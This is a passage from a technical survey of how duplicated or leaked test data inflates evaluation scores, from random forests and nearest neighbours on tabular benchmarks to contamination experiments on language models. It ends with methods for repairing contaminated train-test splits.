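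A forest averages its trees' scores, according to the scikit-learn documentation quoted in the mailing-list thread *random forests and multil-class probability*, so its ranking is much finer than a single tree's. If the scores of positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 88% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.95. The forest can then gain only about 5 points in AUC and 12 in accuracy, while the tree can gain 20 in each.

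Bagging does weaken the effect of memorization on AUC. A copied positive scores about 0.63 plus whatever the other trees add, so an unseen negative that scores 0.8 can still outrank it. If the AUC for pairs of one seen and one unseen record is between 0.975 and 1, a forest with a clean AUC of 0.95 gains 0.5 to 0.95 points when c is 10%. The tree gains 2.0 points, so the gap between their gains is larger in AUC than in accuracy, where the tree gained 2.0 points and the forest 1.2.

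### Roth's results for six algorithms

The table gives Roth's d_z, the consistency of the rise in AUC across datasets, for each algorithm and dose.

| Algorithm | 5% duplication | 10% duplication | 30% duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
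| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

The order broadly follows the mechanisms above, though the positions of Naive Bayes and XGBoost are less certain because they ran on fewer than half of the datasets. Roth also reports that, at a dose of 10%, AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.026 for the models with the most capacity to memorize. The tree's rise in the web summary was 0.024, so if both figures come from the same runs, some other model gained slightly more than the tree but had a lower d_z.

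Duplication raised the tree's AUC more than logistic regression's, and the gap grew from 0.011 at 5% duplication to 0.064 at 30%. Roth describes this growth as an interaction between capacity and duplication, but the simple formula predicts it, because a gap proportional to c grows with the duplication rate. The gap grew by a factor of 5.8 while the duplication rate grew sixfold.

This growth also suggests that Roth's percentages are the share of test rows copied into the training data, so that c equals the dose. If Roth had instead duplicated the rows before the split, c would have risen only from 7.6% to 36.9%, a factor of 4.8. If c does equal the dose, the tree's rise of 0.024 at 10% implies an average clean AUC of about 0.76.

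### Does bagging dilute memorization?

Only 63% of the trees in a random forest train on a given row, so bagging does "dilute" the memorization of individual trees, as Roth writes. But the forest's vote restores nearly all of the lost recall, so dilution can explain little of the difference in accuracy, though it may explain part of the difference in AUC.

Differences in clean error can also lower the forest's d_z without any dilution. Suppose copies close the same share of the gap to a perfect AUC on every dataset. If the tree's gaps on three datasets are 10, 20 and 30 points, their mean is 2.0 times their standard deviation. If the forest's gaps are 2, 10 and 24 points, the ratio is 1.1. The forest has a lower d_z because it is nearly perfect on some datasets and not on others. Both ratios are the same at every dose.

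The experiment in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* supports the idea that forests strongly recall training records. With copies of 20% of the test rows in training, AUC rose by 2.55 points for a forest of 50 trees, 1.35 for nearest neighbours with k = 5, and 0.65 for logistic regression. The three models' average clean AUC was about 0.90, and at that value the simple formula gives a rise of 2.0 points and the maximum possible rise is 3.6. The forest's rise exceeded the simple formula's, although its own clean AUC may have differed from the average. The experiment didn't test an individual decision tree.

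In the same study, selecting columns on the full dataset before the split raised AUC by about 2.5 points for logistic regression and nearest neighbours but only 0.74 for the forest. So a model that gains a lot from duplicates may gain little from another kind of leakage.

Nearest neighbours probably had a higher d_z than the tree at 5% duplication because the tree's scores are noisier. Adding a few rows can change an early split and every split below it, which moves the tree's score up or down at random. This noise is large compared with the inflation when there are few duplicates, and it matters less as duplication increases. A nearest-neighbour model changes only near the added rows, so its results are less noisy. Roth suggests instead that the tree's capacity to memorize needs enough duplicates to take effect, but a fully grown tree recalls a single copy perfectly.

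### An experiment to separate the two explanations

None of these results include separate scores for seen and unseen records, which would settle the question. A researcher could copy a fixed 10% of the test rows into the training data, train forests with different settings, and report accuracy on each group. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Change | If bagging dilutes recall | If clean error explains the difference |
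|---|---|---|
| Turn off bootstrap sampling | Accuracy on seen records rises clearly | Accuracy on seen records was already near 100% and barely changes |
| Increase the number of trees from 1 to 500 | Accuracy on seen records stays well below 100% | Accuracy on seen records approaches 100%, while clean error falls |

A tree trained on a bootstrap sample misses 37% of the copies. If its clean accuracy is 80%, its accuracy on evaluation records with copies in the training data is about 93%, and the duplicates inflate its measured accuracy by 1.3 points. A fully grown tree trained on all the rows gains 2.0 points. The comparison should include both trees because they differ only in bootstrap sampling.

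The researcher should also raise the minimum leaf size from 1 to 20 and limit tree depth. Both changes reduce recall under either explanation, so they show what real dilution looks like. For AUC, the researcher should score the pairs of one seen and one unseen record, where bagging should have its effect. Repeating the experiment with a numerical target would be another check, because bootstrap sampling should clearly reduce recall there.

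### The antioxidant benchmark

In *Leakage-Aware Machine Learning and Deep Learning Benchmarking of Food Antioxidant Capacity Prediction*, Ozkat (2026) compared models that predicted a food's antioxidant content from its name and category, using 3,135 foods. Many foods share a name because laboratories had measured several brands or batches. With a random split, about 36.5% of the test foods shared a name with a training food. Ozkat also trained the models on splits that kept foods with the same name together.

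The scores are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The last column is the inflation divided by the gap between the grouped score and 1.

| Model | Grouped split | Random split | Inflation | Share of the possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup without learning | 0.442 | 0.553 | 0.111 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.610 | 0.663 | 0.053 | 14% |
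| Random forest | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.048 | 11% |
| Recurrent neural network (BiLSTM) | 0.608 | 0.656 | 0.047 | 12% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.028 | 7% |
| XGBoost | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.018 | 5% |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.013 | 4% |
| Small neural network | 0.657 | 0.656 | −0.001 | 0% |

Differences in clean error can't explain why duplicates inflate some models' scores more than others. The forest's gap to a perfect score is only about 1.3 times as large as ridge regression's, but its inflation is almost four times as large. The models differ mainly in how much of their training data they recall, as expected from the mechanisms of forests, nearest neighbours and linear models.

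Foods with the same name weren't exact copies. The table lists dried oregano nine times, with values from 21.4 to 96.6 millimoles per 100 grams, so a model could remember every training entry and still make large errors. The lookup predicts the average value of the training foods with the same name, or the category's median if there are none. Under the random split, it achieved 45% of nearest neighbours' improvement over the category median.

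The small differences in the table are uncertain. The category median can't memorize names, yet its score was also 0.022 higher with the random split, probably because the two splits had different test foods. The learned models' scores had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07 across the five random splits. The results are stronger evidence of a difference between nearest neighbours and the small network than of one between XGBoost and ridge regression.

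Tuning reduced the forest's inflation. Ozkat varied the minimum leaf size and the number of features tried at each split, and chose the settings on validation data. The forest's clean R² rose from 0.573 to 0.656, and its inflation fell from 0.048 to 0.022. The gap between clean R² and a perfect score shrank by only a fifth while inflation fell by more than half, so the tuned forest must also have recalled less of its training data.

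A linear model can also be affected by memorization in its input features. When Ozkat added features learned by two neural networks to ridge regression, the regression's inflation rose from 0.013 to 0.044. The networks had trained on the same foods, so their features could carry memorized values into a model that memorizes little by itself.

### Doubling a breast-cancer dataset

Patgiri, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning*, duplicated every record in a table of 569 breast tumours and split the result at random 100 times. With an 80/20 split, the forest scored 100% in 21 runs, more often than any other model. The single tree and a neural network also reached 100% in their best runs, while naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine never did. Patgiri and colleagues concluded that the forest was the most vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

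The number of perfect runs is a poor measure of vulnerability to duplicates, because it also depends on accuracy on unseen records. About 80% of the 228 test records have their copy in the training set. The other 46 or so form 23 pairs within the test set, and a model gives both records in a pair the same label. The forest's average accuracy on the original data was 95.5%. At that accuracy on the unseen pairs, a forest that recalled every seen record would get all 23 right about 35% of the time.

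A tree with a clean error of 7% and perfect recall would have a perfect run only about 19% of the time. But its inflation would be 5.6 points, compared with 3.6 points for the forest.

The 21 perfect runs show that the forest recalled most copies. If copies had corrected only 63% of its errors on seen records, as they would for a single tree trained on a bootstrap sample, it would have had about two perfect runs in 100. To produce 21, the copies must have corrected about 94% of those errors. This estimate assumes that the clean error was the same as on the original data, but it is consistent with the trees' vote restoring nearly all the recall lost to bootstrap sampling.

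### Conflicting results on dry beans

Gabr, Helmy and Elzanfaly (2022), in *Tracking The Sensitivity of The Learning Models Toward Exact and Near Duplicates*, added exact duplicates to a dataset of 13,611 dry beans. The table shows each model's accuracy.

| Duplicates | Naive Bayes | Linear discriminant analysis | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.54% | 89.72% | 92.53% | 91.31% | 92.31% |
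| 5% | 90.04% | 90.37% | 93.17% | 91.72% | 92.87% |
| 10% | 90.39% | 90.73% | 93.44% | 92.02% | 93.15% |
| 15% | 88.57% | 89.24% | 91.78% | 90.53% | 93.43% |

At 10%, the forest gained 0.84 points and the tree 0.71, the reverse of the order expected from their clean error. But naive Bayes gained 0.85 points and linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear classifier, gained 1.01. Neither can memorize individual rows in a table this large, so most of the increase probably has a cause other than memorization.

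Recall also can't explain why four of the five models fell below their original accuracy at 15%. Gabr and colleagues report only one result per model and dose. If they tested on about 2,700 beans, chance alone would typically move each accuracy by about half a point, and using a different test set at each dose would move several models together. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which model gains more.

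### When duplicates change which model wins

Let model A be worse than model B on unseen records but better on seen ones. Duplicates put A ahead once the contamination rate exceeds

c* = (B's lead on unseen records) / (B's lead on unseen records + A's lead on seen records)

Suppose a tree correctly classifies 80% of unseen records and 100% of seen ones, and a logistic regression correctly classifies 81% and 82%. The regression leads by 1 point on unseen records and the tree leads by 18 points on seen ones, so the tree scores higher overall when c, the share of evaluation records that are seen, exceeds 1/19, or about 5.3%. At a c of 10%, the tree scores 82.0% and the regression 81.1%, so a developer relying on these scores would choose the tree, even though it is less accurate on unseen records.

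If two models both recall every copy, each model's measured error is its clean error times (1 − c), so duplicates shrink the gap between the models but can't reverse their order. In that case, the tree in the earlier example would never overtake the forest, however many duplicates the data contained. The same arithmetic explains why the ranking of large networks barely changed when Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in the CIFAR test sets.

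In the antioxidant benchmark, the small neural network beat nearest neighbours by 0.047 with the grouped split but trailed by 0.007 with the random split. The 0.007 margin is far smaller than the variation between splits, but the loss of the network's lead is consistent with the difference in recall. Ridge regression beat every other single model with both splits.

Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, found a clearer reversal when they compared a random forest with a graph neural network, which learns from the structure of an app's code. The training apps were older than the test apps, but many test apps still had the same or nearly the same representation as a training app. The forest did better on the full test set, but the network did better after the researchers removed those test apps.

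Which ranking matters depends on how people will use the model. A detector in real use will also have to classify apps that match its training data, which favours the forest. Liu and colleagues argue that analysts can catch known malware more easily by its signature, so a learned model is most useful on new apps, where the network was better.

Oversampling before the split can favour a model even more strongly, because nearly every rare test record may then have a copy or variant in training. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* re-examined a study of about 307,000 US health-survey records in which nearest neighbours had beaten the other models. The study had applied SMOTE-ENN to the whole dataset before splitting it. When the critics split the data first, all the models scored much lower, and random forests and boosted trees did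 as well as nearest neighbours or better.

This method favours nearest-neighbour models in two ways. SMOTE's synthetic records lie close to the test records they came from. ENN then deletes records whose neighbours mostly have a different label, so the test set loses many of the records that a nearest-neighbour model would get wrong.

The condition for a reversal also applies to different settings of one model. Suppose nearest neighbours classifies 76% of unseen records and all seen records correctly with k = 1, and 80% of unseen records and 81% of seen records correctly with k = 15. The setting k = 1 looks better once c, the share of seen records in the evaluation data, exceeds 4/23, or about 17%. Tuning on contaminated validation data can therefore select a model that memorizes more and predicts new records worse, and removing the duplicates from the final test set will not undo that choice.

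## Neural networks and language models: the effect of size, repetition and timing

A neural network can also recall training records, and how much it recalls depends on its size. Allamanis tested this in 2018 on a small network that predicts the next token of a program from the few tokens before it. Allamanis varied the network's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The gap between the network's scores with and without copies of training files in the test set grew with its width, both for all tokens and for identifiers alone.

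Allamanis varied the size of the network but not the data, so a wider network also had fewer training tokens per parameter (a number that training adjusts). Later experiments on language models varied size and data separately and found that both matter.

### Why injection is harder for language models

A researcher can retrain a model on tabular data for every fold, seed and dose of duplicates in an afternoon. A language model is pretrained in a single long run over billions of tokens of general text, and few teams can afford many such runs. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) spent six weeks on four graphics processors just to continue training one 7-billion-parameter model for 25,000 steps.

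The corpus may already contain copies of the test items. A model that has learned a question from those copies gains less from injected ones, so the measured effect is too small. Kocyigit and colleagues deleted the affected test examples. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, deleted 7,540 training documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. Bordt and colleagues left their corpus as it was, so their experiment measures the effect of adding copies to any already there. They found long matching passages in the corpus for some questions in three of their seven benchmarks.

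Inserting 10,000 benchmark questions once into a training run of 15.5 billion tokens adds about 500,000 tokens, or 0.003%. In early trials, Bordt and colleagues found that a single copy often changed accuracy by one or two points, which was within their margin of error, so they started at four copies.

In experiments on tabular data, the researcher changes the dose by varying the contamination rate c. In most language-model experiments, every item in the contaminated test set has a copy in the training data, so c is 100% and the inflation is the whole gap between seen and unseen items. The researcher instead varies how many copies each item has, how much other text surrounds them, and when they appear in training.

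### Two ways to afford the experiment

Kocyigit and colleagues trained a clean baseline, then started each contaminated run from one of its checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and replaced a little of the remaining training data with test examples. This let them test 42 conditions at each model size with less than half the compute that separate runs would have needed. The runs share their starting point and data order, which removes much of the random variation between them. But each model size had only one initialisation and one data order, so it is unclear how much the results would change with another baseline.

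The other way is to vary the number of copies between items in the same run. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each test example 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. The examples with no copies are the unseen records. The inserted texts, which also included book passages and invented biographies, together made up 0.08% of the smaller training corpus.

This design fails if copies of one item help the model with another. That is likely in benchmarks, because their questions overlap. Bordt and colleagues found two questions in one benchmark that both ask how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". They filtered out such pairs and then compared a heavily contaminated model with a clean one on 10,000 questions that neither had seen. The contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%, so the contamination hardly affected other questions.

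In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) developed a test for interference between experiments that share a training run, which researchers can use before the full run. For each experiment, they continue training from a checkpoint for a few steps on that experiment's data and measure the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant interference among ten experiments that shared a run. But training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. A closely related benchmark is therefore a poor choice of clean control, because the contamination may raise its score too.

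Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, avoided interference by training a separate model for every dose. Training so many models limited them to at most 344 million parameters per model.

### Leaked translation tests

Kocyigit and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same 325 billion tokens. They then contaminated the training data with 1, 10 or 100 copies of translation tests from a 2023 competition covering ten language pairs. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

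When the copies contained both the original sentence and its translation, in the same format as the test, BLEU rose by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and up to about 30 for the larger one. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much.

Part of this gain could be real, because the test examples are good translations and a model may learn from them. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with the competition's 2024 tests, which were not in the training data and covered five of the same language pairs. On average, the contaminated models improved by up to 26 points more on the 2023 tests than on the 2024 tests. Most of the largest gains therefore came from recalling the test examples.

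Copies of only the original or only the translation had small and inconsistent effects. When the training data contained both as unpaired texts, scores rose more than with the translation alone but less than with the full test format. An audit should therefore check whether the question and answer leaked together, because a rule that flags either side alone will count many leaks that barely affect the score.

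The model also needs some knowledge of the language before it can use the copies. For Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, BLEU stayed below 2 even with 100 copies. Among languages the model did know, translation out of English gained more than translation into English, where the baseline was already better. The earlier rule that inflation depends on room for improvement therefore holds only if the model can recall the material.

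### How many copies it takes

Bordt and colleagues measured how repeating benchmark questions in the training data affects accuracy on a mixture of seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They inserted the copies at random positions throughout training. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule of thumb from 2022.

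| Parameters | Training tokens | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

In Hubble, models trained on 100 billion tokens scored higher on three of the inserted benchmarks when the training data contained just one copy. For models trained on 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies had a weaker effect on nearly every task.

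Schaeffer and colleagues found a much higher threshold on MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. They inserted between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set into the training data. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as clean ones, but at around 100 copies their accuracy jumped to near the maximum. Their largest model had 344 million parameters and 6.9 billion training tokens, almost the same as the second model in the table, which gained 25 points on multiple-choice questions from 12 copies.

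The type of answer probably explains most of the difference. On a multiple-choice question, the model only needs to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. To reproduce a memorized solution, it has to get every token right, so the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, the model reproduces a 100-token solution exactly 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

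Schaeffer and colleagues refined this calculation by measuring how the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, changes along a solution. It fits

loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

where E, A and α are constants fitted for each model and dose. If E is clearly above zero, the chance of reproducing a solution falls exponentially with length. With many copies, E is near zero, and if α is also above 1, the total loss over a solution of any length stays finite, so the model can recite even very long ones.

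The sampling temperature also affects the score. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 halved accuracy for lightly contaminated models and cut it by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. Two teams that use different temperatures can therefore measure very different inflation on the same contaminated model.

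Loss is a more sensitive measure of contamination than accuracy in injection experiments with a low dose. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the test loss of clean models of different sizes and extrapolated it to unlimited compute. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than this limit, including those trained on only one copy of the test data, although one copy did not improve their accuracy. The limit is uncertain because it rests on five small models.

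The highest doses in this experiment are far larger than would plausibly occur by accident. One copy of the MATH test set is 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies equal about a fifth of the smallest model's training budget and 2% of the largest model's. Researchers should report the share of training tokens along with the number of copies, because the number of copies alone doesn't describe the dose.

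### Recall of altered questions

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested their contaminated models on two altered versions of MATH. One kept the numbers and changed the wording, and the other kept the wording and changed the numbers. Models trained on up to 316 copies solved at most 0.04% of either version, the same as clean models. So the models had memorized the text rather than learned to solve the problems. But because clean models scored almost zero, the test could not have detected a small real improvement.

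Wei and colleagues found similarly narrow recall in larger models. One of their benchmarks, WinoGrande, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs that were not in their training data. When the copies were in a multiple-choice format and the test was fill-in-the-blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

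Reworded copies can still inflate scores. Bordt and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters gained more than 20 points after training on rephrased test questions. Wei and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of each invented biography, and it could answer questions about the people described. Near-duplicates probably help a model more when it is larger, when the rewording is more varied, and when it is fine-tuned directly on the questions. An experiment that injects exact copies into a small model's training data may therefore underestimate the effect of near-duplicates on a large model.

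### Timing and dilution

Later training on other text can erase the effect of a copy. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then continued training on clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still scored higher on the inserted questions than on unseen ones, regardless of the number of copies. After 12.5 billion, the difference had disappeared even for questions with 144 copies.

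The later text has to be new. When the researchers instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the effect shrank at first but levelled off above zero. This may be one reason image classifiers recall their training pictures so well, since developers usually make many passes over one fixed dataset.

Part of the mechanism is weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate at step i is γᵢ and the weight decay is λ, the share of an update from step t₁ that is still directly present at step t₂ is the product of (1 − γᵢλ) over the steps in between. For example, with λ = 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, this share falls to 1% after about 150,000 steps.

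In the experiments, models forgot the copies faster than this formula predicts, and they forgot some even without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues therefore use the formula as a cautious estimate for models that they can't retrain. It suggests that OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has forgotten the first 40% of its training data and, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, that the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has forgotten the first 10%.

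The experiments agree that early copies leave the smallest effect on the final model, but they disagree about which timing leaves the largest:

- Kocyigit and colleagues inserted copies 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread them between 30% and 90%. Concentrated copies raised BLEU by up to 60 points at first, and then most of the gain faded. Spread copies left the largest gain at the end.
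- Wei and colleagues inserted copies into single quarters or halves of training. Copies in the first quarter left no measurable memory, while copies in the last quarter left more than copies spread over the whole run.
- Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions whose copies were spread as evenly as possible, ahead of those whose copies were mostly late.

The different end points probably explain much of the disagreement. In Hubble, the last quarter runs to the final step, so the model has little time to forget. In the translation study, training continued for about another 30 billion tokens of clean text after the late copies. Spreading copies evenly also helps the model retain them, because each copy reinforces the one before.

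Spacing also explains a result that seems to contradict complete forgetting. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla amount, with copies of benchmark questions scattered throughout. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. In the earlier experiment, the model forgot 144 copies because they all came early and about 100 new tokens per parameter followed them. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, the 144 copies were on average 1.5 billion tokens apart, or about one token per parameter, which was too few for the model to forget them. With four copies, an average of about 28 tokens per parameter followed the last one, which allowed more forgetting.

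Developers normally shuffle their training data, so accidental copies are usually spread out. Results for spread copies are therefore a better guide to real contamination than results for copies confined to a single early window, which were completely forgotten. A rare leak may still have no detectable effect in a very long run. In the experiments of Bordt and colleagues, 12 scattered copies did not measurably affect a 124-million-parameter model trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount of data.

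### When larger models gain more, and when they lose the gain

The table compares the smallest and largest models in experiments that varied model size. The gains are in accuracy points, except for translation, where they are the highest BLEU gains.

| Experiment | Smaller model | Gain | Larger model | Gain | Tokens per parameter (smaller, larger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 7 billion tokens, 4 copies (Bordt and colleagues) | 124 million | 5 | 1.6 billion | 20 | 56, 4 |
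| Same 325 billion tokens, translation (Kocyigit and colleagues) | 1 billion | 9 | 8 billion | 30 | 325, 41 |
| Data scaled to size, 4 copies (Bordt and colleagues) | 124 million | 6 | 1.6 billion | 16 | 20, 20 |
| Data scaled to size, 144 copies (Bordt and colleagues) | 124 million | 54 | 1.6 billion | 43 | 20, 20 |

In every experiment that compared models of different sizes on the same training data, the larger models gained more from contamination. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model also memorized texts after fewer copies than its 1-billion-parameter model did. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the effect of contamination grew with size among four models trained on the same 210 billion tokens. Part of the reason is that a larger model trained on the same data has fewer tokens per parameter, so it forgets less between seeing the copies and the end of training.

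That can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also gained more from a few copies when the data grew with the model. Four copies corrected 10% of the smallest model's errors, 20% and 31% for the next two sizes, and 32% for the largest. Each copy was a smaller share of the larger models' data, which should have weakened the effect. The gain barely grew between 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters, but two points are too few to tell whether it levels off there.

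With 144 copies, the order reverses. All four models got 95% to 97% of the seen questions right, so the smallest model, which made the most errors on unseen questions, gained the most. For the same reason, a decision tree gains more than a random forest when both recall nearly every copy.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about forgetting. They trained models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount, with all the extra text new. As training continues, general improvement lowers the loss on the test set, but forgetting the copies raises it. Forgetting outweighed improvement in the 34-million-parameter model with 32 or more copies, and in the 93-million-parameter model with as few as one. They conclude that larger models more readily lose the advantage gained from the copies.

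These results could occur even if larger models don't forget faster. A larger model recalls more from a single copy, so it can lose more. The researchers also scaled the extra training to model size, so doubling it gave the larger model 1.9 billion new tokens and the smaller one 0.7 billion.

Bordt and colleagues measured how quickly two versions of OLMo forgot benchmark data. They took a checkpoint from partway through each model's training, inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training data, and then continued training on clean text. Accuracy first rose by 15 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 17 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model lost 96% of its gain over about 3,500 steps, while the larger one had lost 87% after 25,000. The larger model has 5.9 times as many parameters, and when the researchers gave it 5.9 times as many tokens, the two forgetting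 curves nearly coincided.

A larger model needs more new text to forget the same copies, roughly in proportion to its size. If a developer trains a small and a large model on the same corpus, the large one should gain more from the duplicates and keep the gain longer. If the developer scales the corpus with the model, the two should forget at about the same rate. The larger one can still appear to lose its advantage sooner if the number of copies stays fixed and the researcher compares the models at equal multiples of the amount of training text that the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends for each.

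The evidence for this proportional rule comes from only one pair of models, and the largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 8 billion parameters. Leading models are much larger, so applying the rule to them is an extrapolation.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, and often with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for good answers. Neither stage reliably removes the effect of earlier contamination.

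In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four open models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens each. In the contaminated runs, the first 2 billion of these tokens contained five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). Accuracy on the test sets jumped and then fell back, and by the end the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones.

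The researchers then gave both versions the same clean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A gap reappeared, with the contaminated models usually scoring 2 to 4 points higher. The copies had an effect that the scores after pretraining didn't show, so an audit that tests only the pretrained model can miss inflation in the released one.

To find out whether the gap came from recall, the researchers also tested the models on GSMPlus, which contains altered versions of the GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had no advantage on these clean tests, so their gain was inflation. After reinforcement learning, they had a smaller advantage there too, which suggests that they had gained some real skill from the leaked material. As the models got larger, the advantage on GSM8K over GSMPlus grew after fine-tuning and shrank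 after reinforcement learning.

These differences are about as large as the statistical noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if both models score near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±3.8 points, assuming, as the researchers did, that the models' errors are independent. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The gaps nearly all have the same sign, which is better evidence than the size of any one gap. The trends with model size are much less certain.

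Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning could also reduce recall. Fine-tuning their contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test problems when pretraining had included fewer than 10 copies of the test set, made no difference at 10 copies, and raised the loss with more. In most cases where the loss rose, the models still got better at altered problems that they had not been trained on. They had apparently learned some mathematics but forgotten memorized solutions.

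The two experiments are compatible because they make different comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared a contaminated model with a clean one after the same fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim's five copies also fall in the range where fine-tuning helped in the MATH experiment. A drop in a benchmark score after fine-tuning can therefore indicate that the earlier score was inflated, though ordinary forgetting can also cause a drop.

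### Recommendation systems built on language models

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, studied systems that use a language model to predict which films or books a person will like. They deliberately contaminated a 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on a random 10% sample of a recommendation benchmark, including some of its test records. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. They then built the same recommender on the clean and the contaminated model.

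The gain was almost entirely on records that the model had seen. On MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings, AUC rose from about 0.74 to 0.96 for seen records and from about 0.74 to 0.76 for unseen ones. On a set of book ratings, the gains were 11.1% for seen records and 1.0% for unseen ones.

The size of the overall inflation is less clear. If 10% of the test records leaked, these figures imply an overall AUC of at most about 0.80, even if the model correctly ranks every pair of a seen and an unseen record. Yet the researchers report 0.846 elsewhere for the same recommender with a 10% leak. They drew new leaked samples for that test, but random variation between samples is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

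Real leaks usually come mixed with other data, so the researchers also tried a mixture of the leaked records and six times as much data from unrelated benchmarks, such as news clicks and sports products. Across seven recommenders and two benchmarks, AUC rose in six of 14 comparisons and fell in eight. Unrelated data alone lowered AUC by 12% to 26% for three recommenders on MovieLens. This loss can hide the gain from recalling leaked records, so an unchanged or lower total score doesn't rule out inflation. The same problem affects their comparison of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, where AUC changed in no consistent direction. Without separate scores for seen and unseen records, that comparison can't show whether larger models recall more.

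Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe their results as a lower limit on the damage, because LoRA changes only a small part of the model and full training could memorize more. But they injected the leak in a concentrated stage just before building the recommenders, without a long stretch of training on new text afterwards. In the pretraining experiments, such training removed much of the effect, so the gains here could also be larger than those from a leak early in pretraining.

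## Repairing the split and reporting the result

An auditor who has sorted the records into duplicate groups can repair the evaluation in five ways. In rough order of preference, they are:

1. Keep every duplicate group on one side of the split, and retrain.
2. Delete the training records that match a test record, and retrain.
3. Delete the test records that match a training record, and rescore.
4. Replace those test records with new ones, and rescore.
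5. Give each duplicate group the weight of one record in the score.

An auditor who has only a released model or its predictions can't retrain, so they can choose only from the third repair onward. Weighting comes last because it stops repeated records from counting several times but doesn't stop the model from recalling them. It works best combined with another repair.

### What each repair costs

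Keeping groups together loses no data, but it produces a new split, so its scores are not comparable with published ones. Groups also differ in size, which can make the folds uneven. For example, all 906 images in one group of the malware collection Malimg would have to go into the same fold.

Deleting the matching training records leaves the test set unchanged, but the model learns from less data. Zhang and colleagues deleted every training sample that appeared in any of their six evaluation sets, so they could score one retrained model on all six. This removed 14% to 17% of each of three training sets. It also changed the mix of labels. In one set, the share of samples with the lowest human score rose from 27% to 32%.

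This repair applies only to training data that the auditor controls. Several of the document models that Larson and Leach tested on RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned pages, had been pretrained on the archive those pages came from. Larson and Leach note that their repairs cover only fine-tuning and evaluation, and that they did not measure the effect of this pretraining.

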